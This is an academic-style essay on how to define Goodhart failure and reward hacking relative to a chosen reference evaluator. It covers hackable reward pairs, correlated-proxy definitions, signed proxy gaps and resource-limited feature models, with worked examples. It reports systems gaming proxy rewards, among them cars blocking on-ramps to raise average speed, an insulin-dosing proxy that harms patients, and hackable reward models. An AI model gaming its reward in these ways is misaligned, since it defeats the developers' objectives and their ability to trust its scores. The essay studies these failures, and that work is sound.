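# Defining Goodhart failure as divergence from a chosen reference evaluator

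## What it means to measure proxy failure against a chosen reference

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once someone aims at it. The economist Charles Goodhart first made this remark in 1975, about monetary policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit Keith Hoskin with the later reformulation, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Machine learning researchers now use the law to describe what happens when training pushes a system toward a score that only partly reflects what its developers want.

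An everyday example is the school achievement test, which samples a small part of what pupils know. Under ordinary teaching, pupils who know more tend to score higher. Once funding or jobs depend on the scores, teachers have a reason to drill the kinds of question that appear on the test, and scores can rise without pupils knowing more. In a 1976 passage quoted by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that test scores may indicate general achievement well when teaching aims at general competence, but lose that value when they become the goal of teaching.

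Campbell's account distinguishes a test score from the general achievement it is supposed to indicate. Statements of Goodhart's law in AI usually make the same kind of distinction. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), the law predicts that optimizing an imperfect proxy past some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. In an introduction to the mathematics of the subject, OpenAI works in a setting where the true objective can be inspected. It concedes that in practice even human preferences can fail to capture what people really care about, but sets that problem aside.

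No instrument directly measures what pupils know, so education researchers check one test against another. In the United States, each state runs its own tests, often with consequences for schools, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of pupils in every state with much lower stakes. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares the two across the states, grades and subjects with usable data. Between 2009 and 2011, average scores rose by 0.094 standard deviations on the state tests and 0.038 on NAEP. Between 2017 and 2019, they rose by 0.038 on the state tests but fell by 0.018 on NAEP.

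The evidence doesn't quite establish that NAEP is the truth and the state tests are the corrupted measure. As reardon and colleagues point out, teaching to the test or cheating could produce the discrepancy, but so could real progress on material that the state tests cover and NAEP does not. NAEP is also noisy. They put the reliability of its two-year state trends at 0.49, on a scale where 1 would mean no measurement error. By "bias" in the state trends, they mean bias as estimates of the NAEP trends. Their equations also treat NAEP as the biased estimate of the state trend, with a bias of the same size and opposite sign. RAND's older study, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, went further and concluded that there were serious questions about whether the gains on Texas's state test were valid. Its investigation included a comparison of that test with three others in 20 elementary schools.

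Reardon and colleagues, among others, define proxy failure as the divergence of an optimized score from a chosen reference score, without claiming that the reference score is correct. Such a definition is *relativized*, meaning that it refers to a chosen reference where the usual definition refers to the truth.

### Proxies, policies and optimization pressure

The *proxy* is the score that someone optimizes, whether by training a system on it, selecting among outputs or searching for high scorers. The *reference evaluator*, or reference, is the second score, used to check the proxy. The *true objective* is what people really want or what is really valuable, if there is a determinate fact about it. In the school case, the state test is the proxy, NAEP is the reference, and what pupils ought to be learning is the true objective.

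A *policy* is a system's way of acting or answering. For a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to possible answers to each prompt. Training changes those probabilities. The *base policy* is the policy before optimization begins, and *optimization pressure* is how far optimization has pushed a policy toward high proxy scores.

Researchers often measure this pressure by KL divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an optimized policy π and a base policy π₀, it is

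KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over possible answers y. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the optimized policy favors answers that the base policy would rarely give. OpenAI gives a simple case. Suppose someone draws answers from the base policy and keeps the first that falls in some acceptable set. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the chance that a single draw is acceptable, so a filter that passes only the top tenth of answers applies ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

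Another common method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If no scores tie, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy itself to earn more reward, can reach larger divergences. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with it before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to get that far. KL is an imperfect measure of optimization pressure because best-of-n tends to achieve more per nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences, so equal KL under different methods need not mean equal progress. KL also doesn't measure whether a change was for the better.

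### A relation with five places

"The proxy failed" is an incomplete statement, just as "the station is closer" is. A complete verdict has to specify the proxy, the reference it fails against, the range of policies, the starting point, and the kind of divergence. Changing any of these may change the verdict, even if the system stays the same.

The range of policies matters because two scores can agree on every policy that a short training run would reach but disagree on others. Formal definitions of reward hacking account for this. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues that applies to a pair of reward functions only relative to a set of policies.

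Whether an agent has made things worse depends on the starting point for comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that theoretical work on misaligned AI often compares an agent with the best achievable performance. An agent can fall well short of the best and still do good, so this comparison cannot separate a disappointing result from a harmful one. They propose calling performance detrimental only when it yields less value than not deploying the agent at all. They also want a measure of degree, since a robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline without causing a catastrophe. Studies of training usually start from the base policy instead, and a system could do badly by one of these comparisons and well by the other.

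### Gap, growing gap and downturn

Writers on Goodhart's law use the same name for several patterns with quite different implications. Let P be a policy's proxy score and R its reference score, on a shared scale.

A *gap* is the difference P − R for a single policy. A gap may be harmless by itself. If a lenient grader gives every essay ten points more than a strict one, the gap is always ten, but both graders rank the essays identically, so a student who writes to raise one grader's score will also raise the other's.

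A *growing gap* means that P − R is larger for a later policy than for an earlier one, so the proxy has gained more than the reference. The state tests and NAEP show this pattern from 2009 to 2011, when scores on both rose. The gap can also grow when the reference does not improve. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained with a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the reward that the paper treats as true stayed near zero.

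A *downturn* is a stretch in which the proxy rises while the reference falls, as happened with the two kinds of test between 2017 and 2019. When both scores use the same scale, every downturn is also a growing gap, but a gap can grow without a downturn. A downturn is easier to establish in one respect, because it depends only on whether each score rises or falls, so the two scores can have different units.

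The gap between a proxy and a goal can grow without limit even while the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi model the proxy as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy, and model optimization as keeping only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m. If the goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, with variances 2 and 1, then for large m the surviving cases have an average proxy score of roughly m and an average goal value of roughly 2m/3, so the gap grows like m/3. Within these cases, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks toward zero, so the proxy becomes nearly useless for ranking them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law because the goal still improves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had earlier distinguished a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure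 is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. All of these definitions refer to a true goal, but the same patterns can appear when a chosen reference takes its place.

AI researchers do not agree on what counts as Goodhart failure. *Better Call Reward* presents its flat reference curve as the signature of Goodhart's law, whereas Karwowski and colleagues require the curve to decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for the difference between true and proxy reward and "reward hacking" for optimization that degrades the true reward. This distinction is useful because a growing gap may only mean that the proxy overstates progress, while a decline means that further optimization is making things worse by the reference.

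An invented example shows how much measured proxy failure depends on the choice of reference. Suppose a developer saves a model at three points in training, starting with the base policy, and scores each of these checkpoints with the proxy and with two references.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Reference A | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Reference B | 40 | 50 | 60 |
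| Gap against A | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Gap against B | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The gap grows against both references, but only the score from A falls between the second and third checkpoints. A developer who uses A would go back to checkpoint 2, and one who uses B would keep checkpoint 3 and perhaps train for longer. The gaps at checkpoint 2 would have misled them, because the gap was larger against B, whose score doesn't fall.

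The result also depends on the other terms of the relation, such as the range of checkpoints and the starting point of the comparison. If the range covers only the first two checkpoints, the downturn against reference A disappears. Measured by A, it is correct to report checkpoint 3 as either a gain of 5 over the base policy or a loss of 10 from checkpoint 2.

The relativized definition gives no basis for choosing A over B. Averaging them is also a choice, because the average is a third reference. Its values are 40, 52.5 and 52.5, which lead to a different conclusion from either A or B: the second half of training made no difference.

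Real references can disagree this sharply. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer. Strong AI judges applying the rubrics preferred the trained model, while strong AI judges comparing overall quality without a rubric preferred the base model.

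### How a reference gets its place

If the definition does not choose the reference, somebody has to, and people do so on quite different grounds.

Sometimes an experimenter stipulates the reference evaluator. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized a policy against an imperfect reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences, and scored the results with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their finding that optimizing the imperfect model can eventually lower the gold score. The gold model cannot be wrong within such an experiment, because the experimenter chose it as the standard. A critic can only object that the standard has little bearing outside the experiment.

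In other cases people choose a reference because they think it is more accurate than the proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues check their training judge against a panel of three frontier models from different developers, which they call "a stronger reference, not ground truth". That the panel is stronger is a factual claim and needs evidence. They support it by reporting that the panel members score between 79.4 and 81.3 against human graders on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that runs to 100, and that human graders agree with one another about as well. But accuracy is always relative to some standard, in this case the human graders, and someone could ask why they are the right standard.

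A reference may also come from someone who is entitled to decide. If a couple hire an architect to design their house, their opinion of the plans counts because it is their house, even if the architect has better taste. To undermine this kind of reference, someone would have to show that the couple lack the standing to decide (the house belongs to someone else) or that the recorded score does not express their decision (they ticked the wrong box).

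These grounds can favor different evaluators in the same case. Teachers have little reason to coach pupils for NAEP because its stakes are low, which is an argument for its accuracy. But a state sets the content standards for its own tests, and its officials could reply that they have the authority to decide what their schools should teach, so NAEP is the test that measures the wrong content. The dispute cannot be settled from the scores alone, because it is partly about whether accuracy or authority should take priority.

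### Leaving truth out and denying that there is any

A relativized definition does not mention a true objective. The claim that no true objective exists is separate and much stronger.

An engineer can define measurement error relative to a chosen reference and still believe that a steel rod has a true length. The international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. The error is known when the reference is a value fixed by convention, and unknown when the reference is supposed to be the unique true value. The draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), extends this approach to accuracy and related terms. It treats true values as a special case of reference values, partly to accommodate metrologists who differ over the use of "true value".

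Some writers defend the stronger claim about human values. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Steiner argues for comparing different models of human preferences with one another because "there are no True Values" (*Goodhart: Endgame*, the closing post). Anyone who accepts this needs a definition of proxy failure that does not rely on true values, because the usual definition would refer to something that does not exist. But a developer who is convinced that some answers really are better for patients than others may still use a relativized definition, because they have a panel's scores but no access to the truth.

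The definition therefore requires little, but it leaves two questions open. The first is whether anyone has a reason to stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint or repair the proxy when optimizing it starts to lower the score on a reference that nobody claims is correct, and if so, what justifies that reason. The second is whether the people who build and rely on these systems can manage with such verdicts or need more than a chosen reference.

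## Formal definitions and where they rely on a true reward

Formal definitions of reward hacking usually refer to a proxy and a "true reward". A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy's score under that function is its expected reward. We can test whether a definition depends on the word "true" by replacing the true reward with another reference function, such as the grades of a chosen panel, and checking whether the formula still gives an answer. All the definitions below still give one, and the theorems proved about them still hold. But the definitions require different amounts of information about the reference function, and each leaves some choices to the person applying it.

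### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to identify when raising a proxy score could lower the true one. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁(π) is the expected score of π under R₁ and J₂(π) is its expected score under R₂. Moving from π to π′ then raises one score and lowers the other. If no two policies in the set produce such a disagreement, the pair is unhackable. A tie in one of the scores does not count as a disagreement.

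Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function gives points for each room cleaned. The householder's function is (1, 1, 1), or one point per room. The table compares it with two narrower functions that a designer might use as proxies.

| What the robot does | Attic only (1, 0, 0) | Attic and bedroom (1, 1, 0) | All rooms (1, 1, 1) |
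|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cleans the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips a coin and cleans the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the attic-only proxy, the robot raises its score by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, but the householder's score drops from 2 to 1, so the pair is hackable. Rewarding the bedroom as well removes the problem, as long as the robot always follows a fixed plan. The robot can then raise its proxy score only by cleaning more of the two rewarded rooms. At worst it skips the kitchen in exchange, so the number of clean rooms cannot fall.

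A proxy can also leave out differences in importance. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the householder, a proxy that gives one point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together but earns fewer points.

The coin flip in the last row of the table shows how fragile the safe cases are. Compared with cleaning the kitchen for certain, it raises the attic-and-bedroom score from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the householder's score from 1 to 0.5. So a pair that was unhackable over fixed plans becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions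 at random, then either one of the functions gives every policy the same score or both functions rank the policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.)

The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum. In the robot's case, a policy is described by three probabilities, one for each room, and the points are the weights. Suppose a policy cleans each room half the time. Raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 adds 0.1 to the attic-and-bedroom score and takes 0.1 from the householder's. A change like this exists whenever the two functions rank policies differently and neither is constant. The change can be arbitrarily small, so the problem remains even among only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for both sets.

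By contrast, in a finite set of policies, such as the saved checkpoints of a training run, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. In the earlier invented example with three checkpoints, the proxy and reference A are hackable because A's score drops from 55 to 45 while the proxy rises from 60 to 80. The proxy and reference B are unhackable because they rank the checkpoints identically. Adding a checkpoint can make an unhackable pair hackable but never the reverse, since one disagreement is enough to make a pair hackable.

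### Which function is the standard

Hackability is symmetric because exchanging π and π′ in the definition also exchanges the roles of the two reward functions. If R₁ is hackable against R₂, then R₂ is hackable against R₁. A robot that learns to clean as many rooms as possible could clean the bedroom and kitchen instead of the attic. A second householder who cared only about the attic would object to this, just as the first householder objected to the robot that cleaned only the attic.

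Skalse and colleagues find the symmetry counterintuitive, because their motivation treats the proxy and the true reward differently. They consider three ways to break it, none of which makes safe proxies easier to find. Restricting the definition to sequences of policies along which the proxy score rises changes nothing, because any two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders already form such a sequence. Restricting it to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help either, because the impossibility result covers them too. The third option is a one-way relation called *simplification*, which is stricter than unhackability. A proxy simplifies the true reward if it gives equal scores to some policies that differ in true reward, but never reverses a ranking or separates policies that are equal in true reward.

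They still consider the symmetry the main problem with their definition's strictness. A complex behavior with a low proxy score and a high true score is enough to make a pair hackable, even if training on the proxy would almost never reach it. They point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviors of this kind worry them more, because a system could come across one early in training. Developers would then learn to trust the proxy before further training lowered the true reward. They suggest that later work should account for how likely training is to encounter each sequence of policies.

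The symmetry is useful for a relativized definition because it shows that the formula is the same whichever function is the standard. The direction comes from outside the formula, because a developer optimizes one score and uses the other as a check. According to an appendix to the paper, the definitions depend only on how each function orders the policies. A chosen reference can therefore replace the true reward without changing the theorems, as long as it is also a reward function of the kind the paper studies.

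Suppose two people choose different references, A and B, which both distinguish between policies but do not rank them identically. The theorem about stochastic policies implies that no proxy that also distinguishes between policies can be unhackable against both, because it would have to rank policies exactly as A does and exactly as B does. The two references are also hackable against each other, so someone who trained a system directly on A would be using a hackable proxy by the standard of B.

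Over such a large set of policies, almost every pair is hackable, so the label conveys little. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Marklund and colleagues object that hackability doesn't indicate whether the policy produced by optimizing the proxy does good or harm. An unhackable proxy can also be useless for training. For example, a constant proxy is unhackable against every reference because it ranks all policies equally, which leaves training with nothing to optimize.

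### Correlated proxies and the base policy

Suppose someone optimizes the true reward with its sign reversed. The true reward will fall, and the two functions are hackable by the definition above. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that this is not reward hacking, because the reversed function was never a reasonable proxy. They say a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from functions that plainly fail to represent the goal. It should also include a threshold, because a mediocre true reward is not necessarily the result of hacking.

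They meet both requirements with a base policy. They argue that designers usually imagine some typical behavior and choose a score that captures their goal under that behavior. In one of their test cases, a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under ordinary driving. But when the self-driving cars learn to maximize average speed, they block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps stop completely.

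In their formal definition, a function P is a proxy for R if the two have a positive correlation over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy:

r = E[(P − mean of P)(R − mean of R)] / (σ_P σ_R) > 0,

where σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of P and R, and all the averages are taken over the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for P scores lower on R than the base policy does.

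An invented example with four possible outcomes shows how the two conditions work.

| Outcome | Proxy | Reference | Base probability | Base probability with D more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.299 | 0.29 |
| D | 10 | −10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

When the base policy produces D with probability 0.001, it averages 2.007 on the proxy and 1.987 on the reference. The covariance of the two scores is 0.503 and their standard deviations are 0.814 and 0.862, so the correlation is 0.503 / (0.814 × 0.862), or about 0.72, and the function qualifies as a proxy. The policy with the highest proxy score always produces D and scores −10 on the reference, which is below the base average, so optimizing the proxy to its maximum is reward hacking.

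If the base policy produces D with probability 0.01, the correlation is about −0.23. The same function then no longer counts as a proxy, and optimizing it no longer counts as reward hacking, although it still leads to a score of −10. The correlation changes sign when D's probability reaches about 0.0062, if C's probability falls by as much as D's rises. If the base policy never produces D, the correlation is exactly 1.

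One reason to count a failure as hacking only if it was rare before optimization is that a designer could easily miss a rare failure when choosing the score. If a designer scores 200 outputs of the base policy with both functions, the chance of seeing D at least once is 87 percent when its probability is 0.01, and 18 percent when its probability is 0.001. A designer who misses a one-in-a-hundred disaster has probably been careless in choosing the score, whereas a one-in-a-thousand disaster may come to light only through optimization. This distinction helps explain what went wrong, but it matters less for deciding whether to keep the trained system, because −10 is below the base average either way.

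Unlike hackability, this definition has a direction. If someone optimized the reference and checked the result with the proxy, the best policy would always produce C. Its proxy score would be 3, above the base average of 2.007, so no hacking would occur. The direction depends on which score someone optimized, not on which score is true.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies both definitions to the same two policies, which shows how close the definitions are. One is the base policy, which the paper calls a "reference policy" although it is a starting point, not an evaluator. The other is the policy that scores highest on the repaired proxy. If the set contains only these two policies, the proxy is hackable exactly when optimization has raised the proxy score and lowered the reference score. Apart from the correlation condition and the treatment of ties,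 this is the test that Laidlaw and colleagues propose.

The same paper also uses a stricter standard, under which a proxy is *misspecified* if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the policy that maximizes the true reward. In the three-checkpoint example, the checkpoint with the highest proxy score gets 45 from reference A, which is above the base policy's 40 but below checkpoint 2's 55. Among those checkpoints, the proxy is misspecified and hackable, but no reward hacking has occurred in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues.

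Marklund and colleagues object that this definition leaves the choice of base policy open. If the base policy is good, another policy can fall below it and still do more good than harm. They also point out that a single threshold doesn't measure how far below it a policy falls. In the example with four outcomes, the base average is 1.987, so the definition puts a policy that scores 1.98 in the same class as one that scores −10. Both objections apply equally to a true reward and to a chosen reference.

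### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from their definition. If a policy π does nothing that the base policy π₀ never does, then

[J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × {[J_P(π) − J_P(π₀)] / σ_P − √[(1 − r²) χ²]}.

The left side is the improvement in R, measured in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. The first term on the right is the corresponding improvement in the proxy. The second term is a penalty that depends on the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two policies. Like KL divergence, χ² is zero when the policies behave identically, but it grows much faster when the new policy favors things that the base policy rarely does.

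For a policy that always produces one outcome, χ² is 1/p − 1, where p is the outcome's base probability. In the example with D at 0.001, a policy that always produces C has a χ² of 2.34. The formula guarantees that this policy improves on the reference by at least 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.18 points, and the actual improvement is 1.01 points. A policy that always produces D has a χ² of 999, which makes the right side of the formula about −17, so its huge proxy score does not guarantee any improvement.

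Apart from the units, the only fact about R that this guarantee uses is its correlation with P. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on this by looking for the policy with the best worst-case score over all functions that have a given correlation with the proxy. The mean and standard deviation of these functions under the base policy don't affect which policy is best, because changing them shifts and rescales every policy's worst-case score in the same way.

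In the example, their formula gives a worst-case improvement of 0.23 standard deviations for always producing C, slightly better than the earlier guarantee. For always producing D, it gives a worst-case loss of 13.9 standard deviations. This equals the loss on the example's reference, so no reference with the same correlation could be worse for that policy. The correlation does not constrain the reference's scores for outputs the base policy never produces, so the worst-case score there can be arbitrarily low.

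This approach covers a whole class of references, but the developer still has to choose r, which Liu and colleagues treat as an adjustable setting. A lower value admits more functions and leads to more cautious policies.

Both papers assume that the true reward is hidden, so nobody can calculate its correlation with the proxy. If the reference is instead a panel of judges, a developer can score a sample of the base policy's outputs with both the panel and the proxy and estimate r directly. The estimate can still be misleading. In the example where D has probability 0.001, a sample of 200 outputs has an 82 percent chance of containing no D, and the estimated correlation would then be 1.

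Laidlaw and colleagues also apply their definition to five simulated tasks. In each, the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone lowers the true reward below the base policy's. In the insulin-dosing task, where the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, the true reward falls from about −73,000 to −599,000. Most of these tasks came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the results show that the definition covers recognized cases but are weaker evidence that it excludes the cases it should.

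One of the five tasks, reinforcement learning from human feedback, already uses a chosen reference. In this method, developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model. Here a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the "true reward". Training on the small model's scores without any restraint lowers the language model's true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. In the other four tasks, the researchers also train a policy directly on the true reward as an upper limit for comparison. They leave this out for the language model because they found the larger reward model could itself be hacked.

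Their own definition can't express that finding while the larger model remains the standard, because the policy with the highest score on a function cannot score below the base policy on the same function. Calling the larger model hacked requires treating it as a proxy and judging the results by something else, such as a person's reading of the answers. The researchers were therefore prepared to overrule the reference that served as the "true reward" in this experiment.

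### The signed gap

Other definitions measure how far the proxy exceeds the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the *signed proxy gap* as the gap from the previous section, with the true reward in place of the reference. Wahi calls true reward "an idealization" and recommends that researchers state what their independent evaluation measures.

The gap between the two scores is meaningful only if they share a scale, because changing the offset or units of either score changes the gap. An offset alone does no harm, as with the lenient grader in the previous section. If the proxy always equals the reference plus a constant, best-of-n sampling picks the same answers with either score. By the definitions above, the pair is unhackable and the correlation is 1.

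*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), however, defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some action in some situation. This harmless proxy would meet that definition if c were large enough. The paper measures a policy's misalignment by the average absolute difference between the two rewards, which here would equal |c| for every policy, including the best one.

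Wahi suggests subtracting the base policy's gap from the policy's gap to remove a constant offset, but the result still depends on the units of the scores. In the example with three checkpoints, the proxy scores are 40, 60 and 80, the reference B scores are 40, 50 and 60, and the gap grows from 0 to 10 to 20. If the same judges used units half the size, their scores would be 80, 100 and 120. The gap would then be −40 at every checkpoint and the corrected gap would be zero, even though the quality of the checkpoints had not changed.

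Even on a shared scale, the gap can grow without a loss, as the legal reasoning model in the previous section showed. A small gap at the start of optimization is also little reassurance. Wahi gives an example with five possible answers, a base policy whose true reward averages 0.31, and two alternative proxies. The first proxy averages 0.30 under the base policy, so its gap is close to zero, but it gives its highest score to a rare and poor answer. As n grows, best-of-n sampling with this proxy first raises the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10. The second proxy overrates the most common answer and has a gap of 0.44 from the start, and selecting with it gives worse results than the base policy.

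Under the base policy, the proxy with almost no gap has a correlation of about 0.93 with the true reward, and the other function has a correlation of about −0.43. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would therefore cover the delayed failure but exclude the immediate one, because the second function never qualified as a proxy.

Wahi does not treat the gap as a sufficient test. The paper uses a downturn, which needs no shared scale, as an operational sign of over-optimization. It also advises reporting the two scores separately, so that readers can tell whether a gap grew because the reference score fell or because the proxy score rose faster.

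### What the reference has to supply

Hackability requires the least from a reference, which only has to rank policies. A panel could rank three checkpoints without saying how far apart they are, and a developer could compare that ranking with the proxy's. But a ranking of individual outcomes is not always enough to rank policies. In the example with four outcomes, a policy that produces C 90% of the time and D otherwise averages 1.7 on the reference, which is worse than always producing B. If D's reference score were 0 instead of −10, D would still be the worst outcome, but the same policy would average 2.7 and do better than always producing B.

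Correlation also depends on the sizes of these differences. When D has a base probability of 0.01, raising its reference score from −10 to 0 raises the correlation from −0.23 to about 0.49, so the function counts as a proxy again. Changing the reference's units or adding a constant to all its scores affects neither the correlation nor the comparison with the base policy. The signed gap, however, requires the reference to use the same units and zero as the proxy.

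These definitions also leave some choices to whoever applies them. For hackability, the main choice is the set of policies, because a large enough set makes nearly every pair hackable. For correlated proxies, the main choice is the base policy, which determines both what counts as a proxy and how badly a system must do before it counts as hacking. The gap requires choosing how to put the two scores on one scale and how large a difference is acceptable.

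None of the definitions sets a minimum standard for the reference. A developer could use a copy of the proxy as the reference. The pair would then be unhackable, the correlation would be 1, the policy that scores highest on the proxy could never score below the base policy on the reference, and the gap would always be zero. Anyone can therefore avoid an unfavorable verdict by choosing a bad enough reference, and no calculation with these formulas will reveal it.

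## How much structure the reference must have

With the definitions above, a developer can classify a policy after scoring it on both the proxy and the reference. Predicting failure before scoring requires a theorem with assumptions about the reference. Some references provide a numerical scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful. Others provide only a ranking, which is all that hackability requires. A reference could even identify only the best outcome, without ranking the others.

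Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, shows how much of this structure a proof needs. It revises a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Neth writes only about true utility, but the results, like the definitions above, can also be read as claims about any chosen reference, because the proofs never rely on the scores being correct.

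### A world with limited resources

The model represents a state of the world as a list of numerical features, such as how much happiness and how much beauty it contains. Each feature has a minimum value. Every state has a cost that rises with each feature, and only states within a fixed cost limit are feasible. The reference score depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them and leaves at least one *unmentioned*. Each score rises with every feature it depends on.

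Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Suppose no feature can fall below zero and the designers use the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality as their proxy. The best system by the designers' standard would have all four features at 5, for a total of 20. The system with the highest proxy score would have ad revenue and engagement quality at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

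Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If optimization converges to a feasible state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Suppose the community's well-being were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy score unchanged and free resources that could be used to increase ad revenue, which would raise the proxy score. The state therefore could not have had the highest proxy score.

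This proof relies on the proxy, the cost limit and the optimizer's freedom to trade one feature for another, and it doesn't use the reference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer had to leave the features the proxy omits unchanged, the designers could choose a proxy that increased only when the reference did. The reference is needed only to judge whether the result is bad, and sometimes it isn't. In one of Neth's examples, two features x and y can add up to at most 5, the reference is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximizes the reference.

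A proof of proxy failure therefore needs a further premise: that it is bad for the unmentioned features to reach their minimums.

### One optimum and two starting points

Neth's main example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. A state is feasible if x and y are both at least 0 and 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The reference is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure.

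An optimizer must set y to zero to maximize x. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 2^x = 19, so x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25. The reference score is also about 4.25. The highest reference score is about 6.64, reached when 2^x = 2^y = 10 and each feature is about 3.32.

Whether the proxy has failed depends on where optimization began, even when the proxy, the reference, the cost limit and the final state are the same. A world that started at (3, 3) had a reference score of 6 and has lost 1.75, while one that started at (2, 2) had a score of 4 and has gained 0.25.

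The optimizer's route can also matter, and the model does not specify it. Suppose an optimizer starts at (3, 3), uses up the spare resources to raise x, and then gives up y for more x.

| State (x, y) | Proxy | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), the same optimizer would first raise x to 4 and then follow the last rows of the table. The reference score would climb from 4 to 6 and then drop to 4.25, a net gain despite the downturn. An optimizer that moved in a straight line from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0) would raise the reference score slowly but steadily, with no downturn.

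### Compactness

To show that optimization does harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, ignoring the features' minimums, the states within the cost limit that score at least as high as any given reference score, however low, form a closed and bounded set. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually exceed the cost limit or fall below the given score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that Compactness holds when, among other things, each feature's benefit per unit of cost shrinks toward zero as the feature grows.

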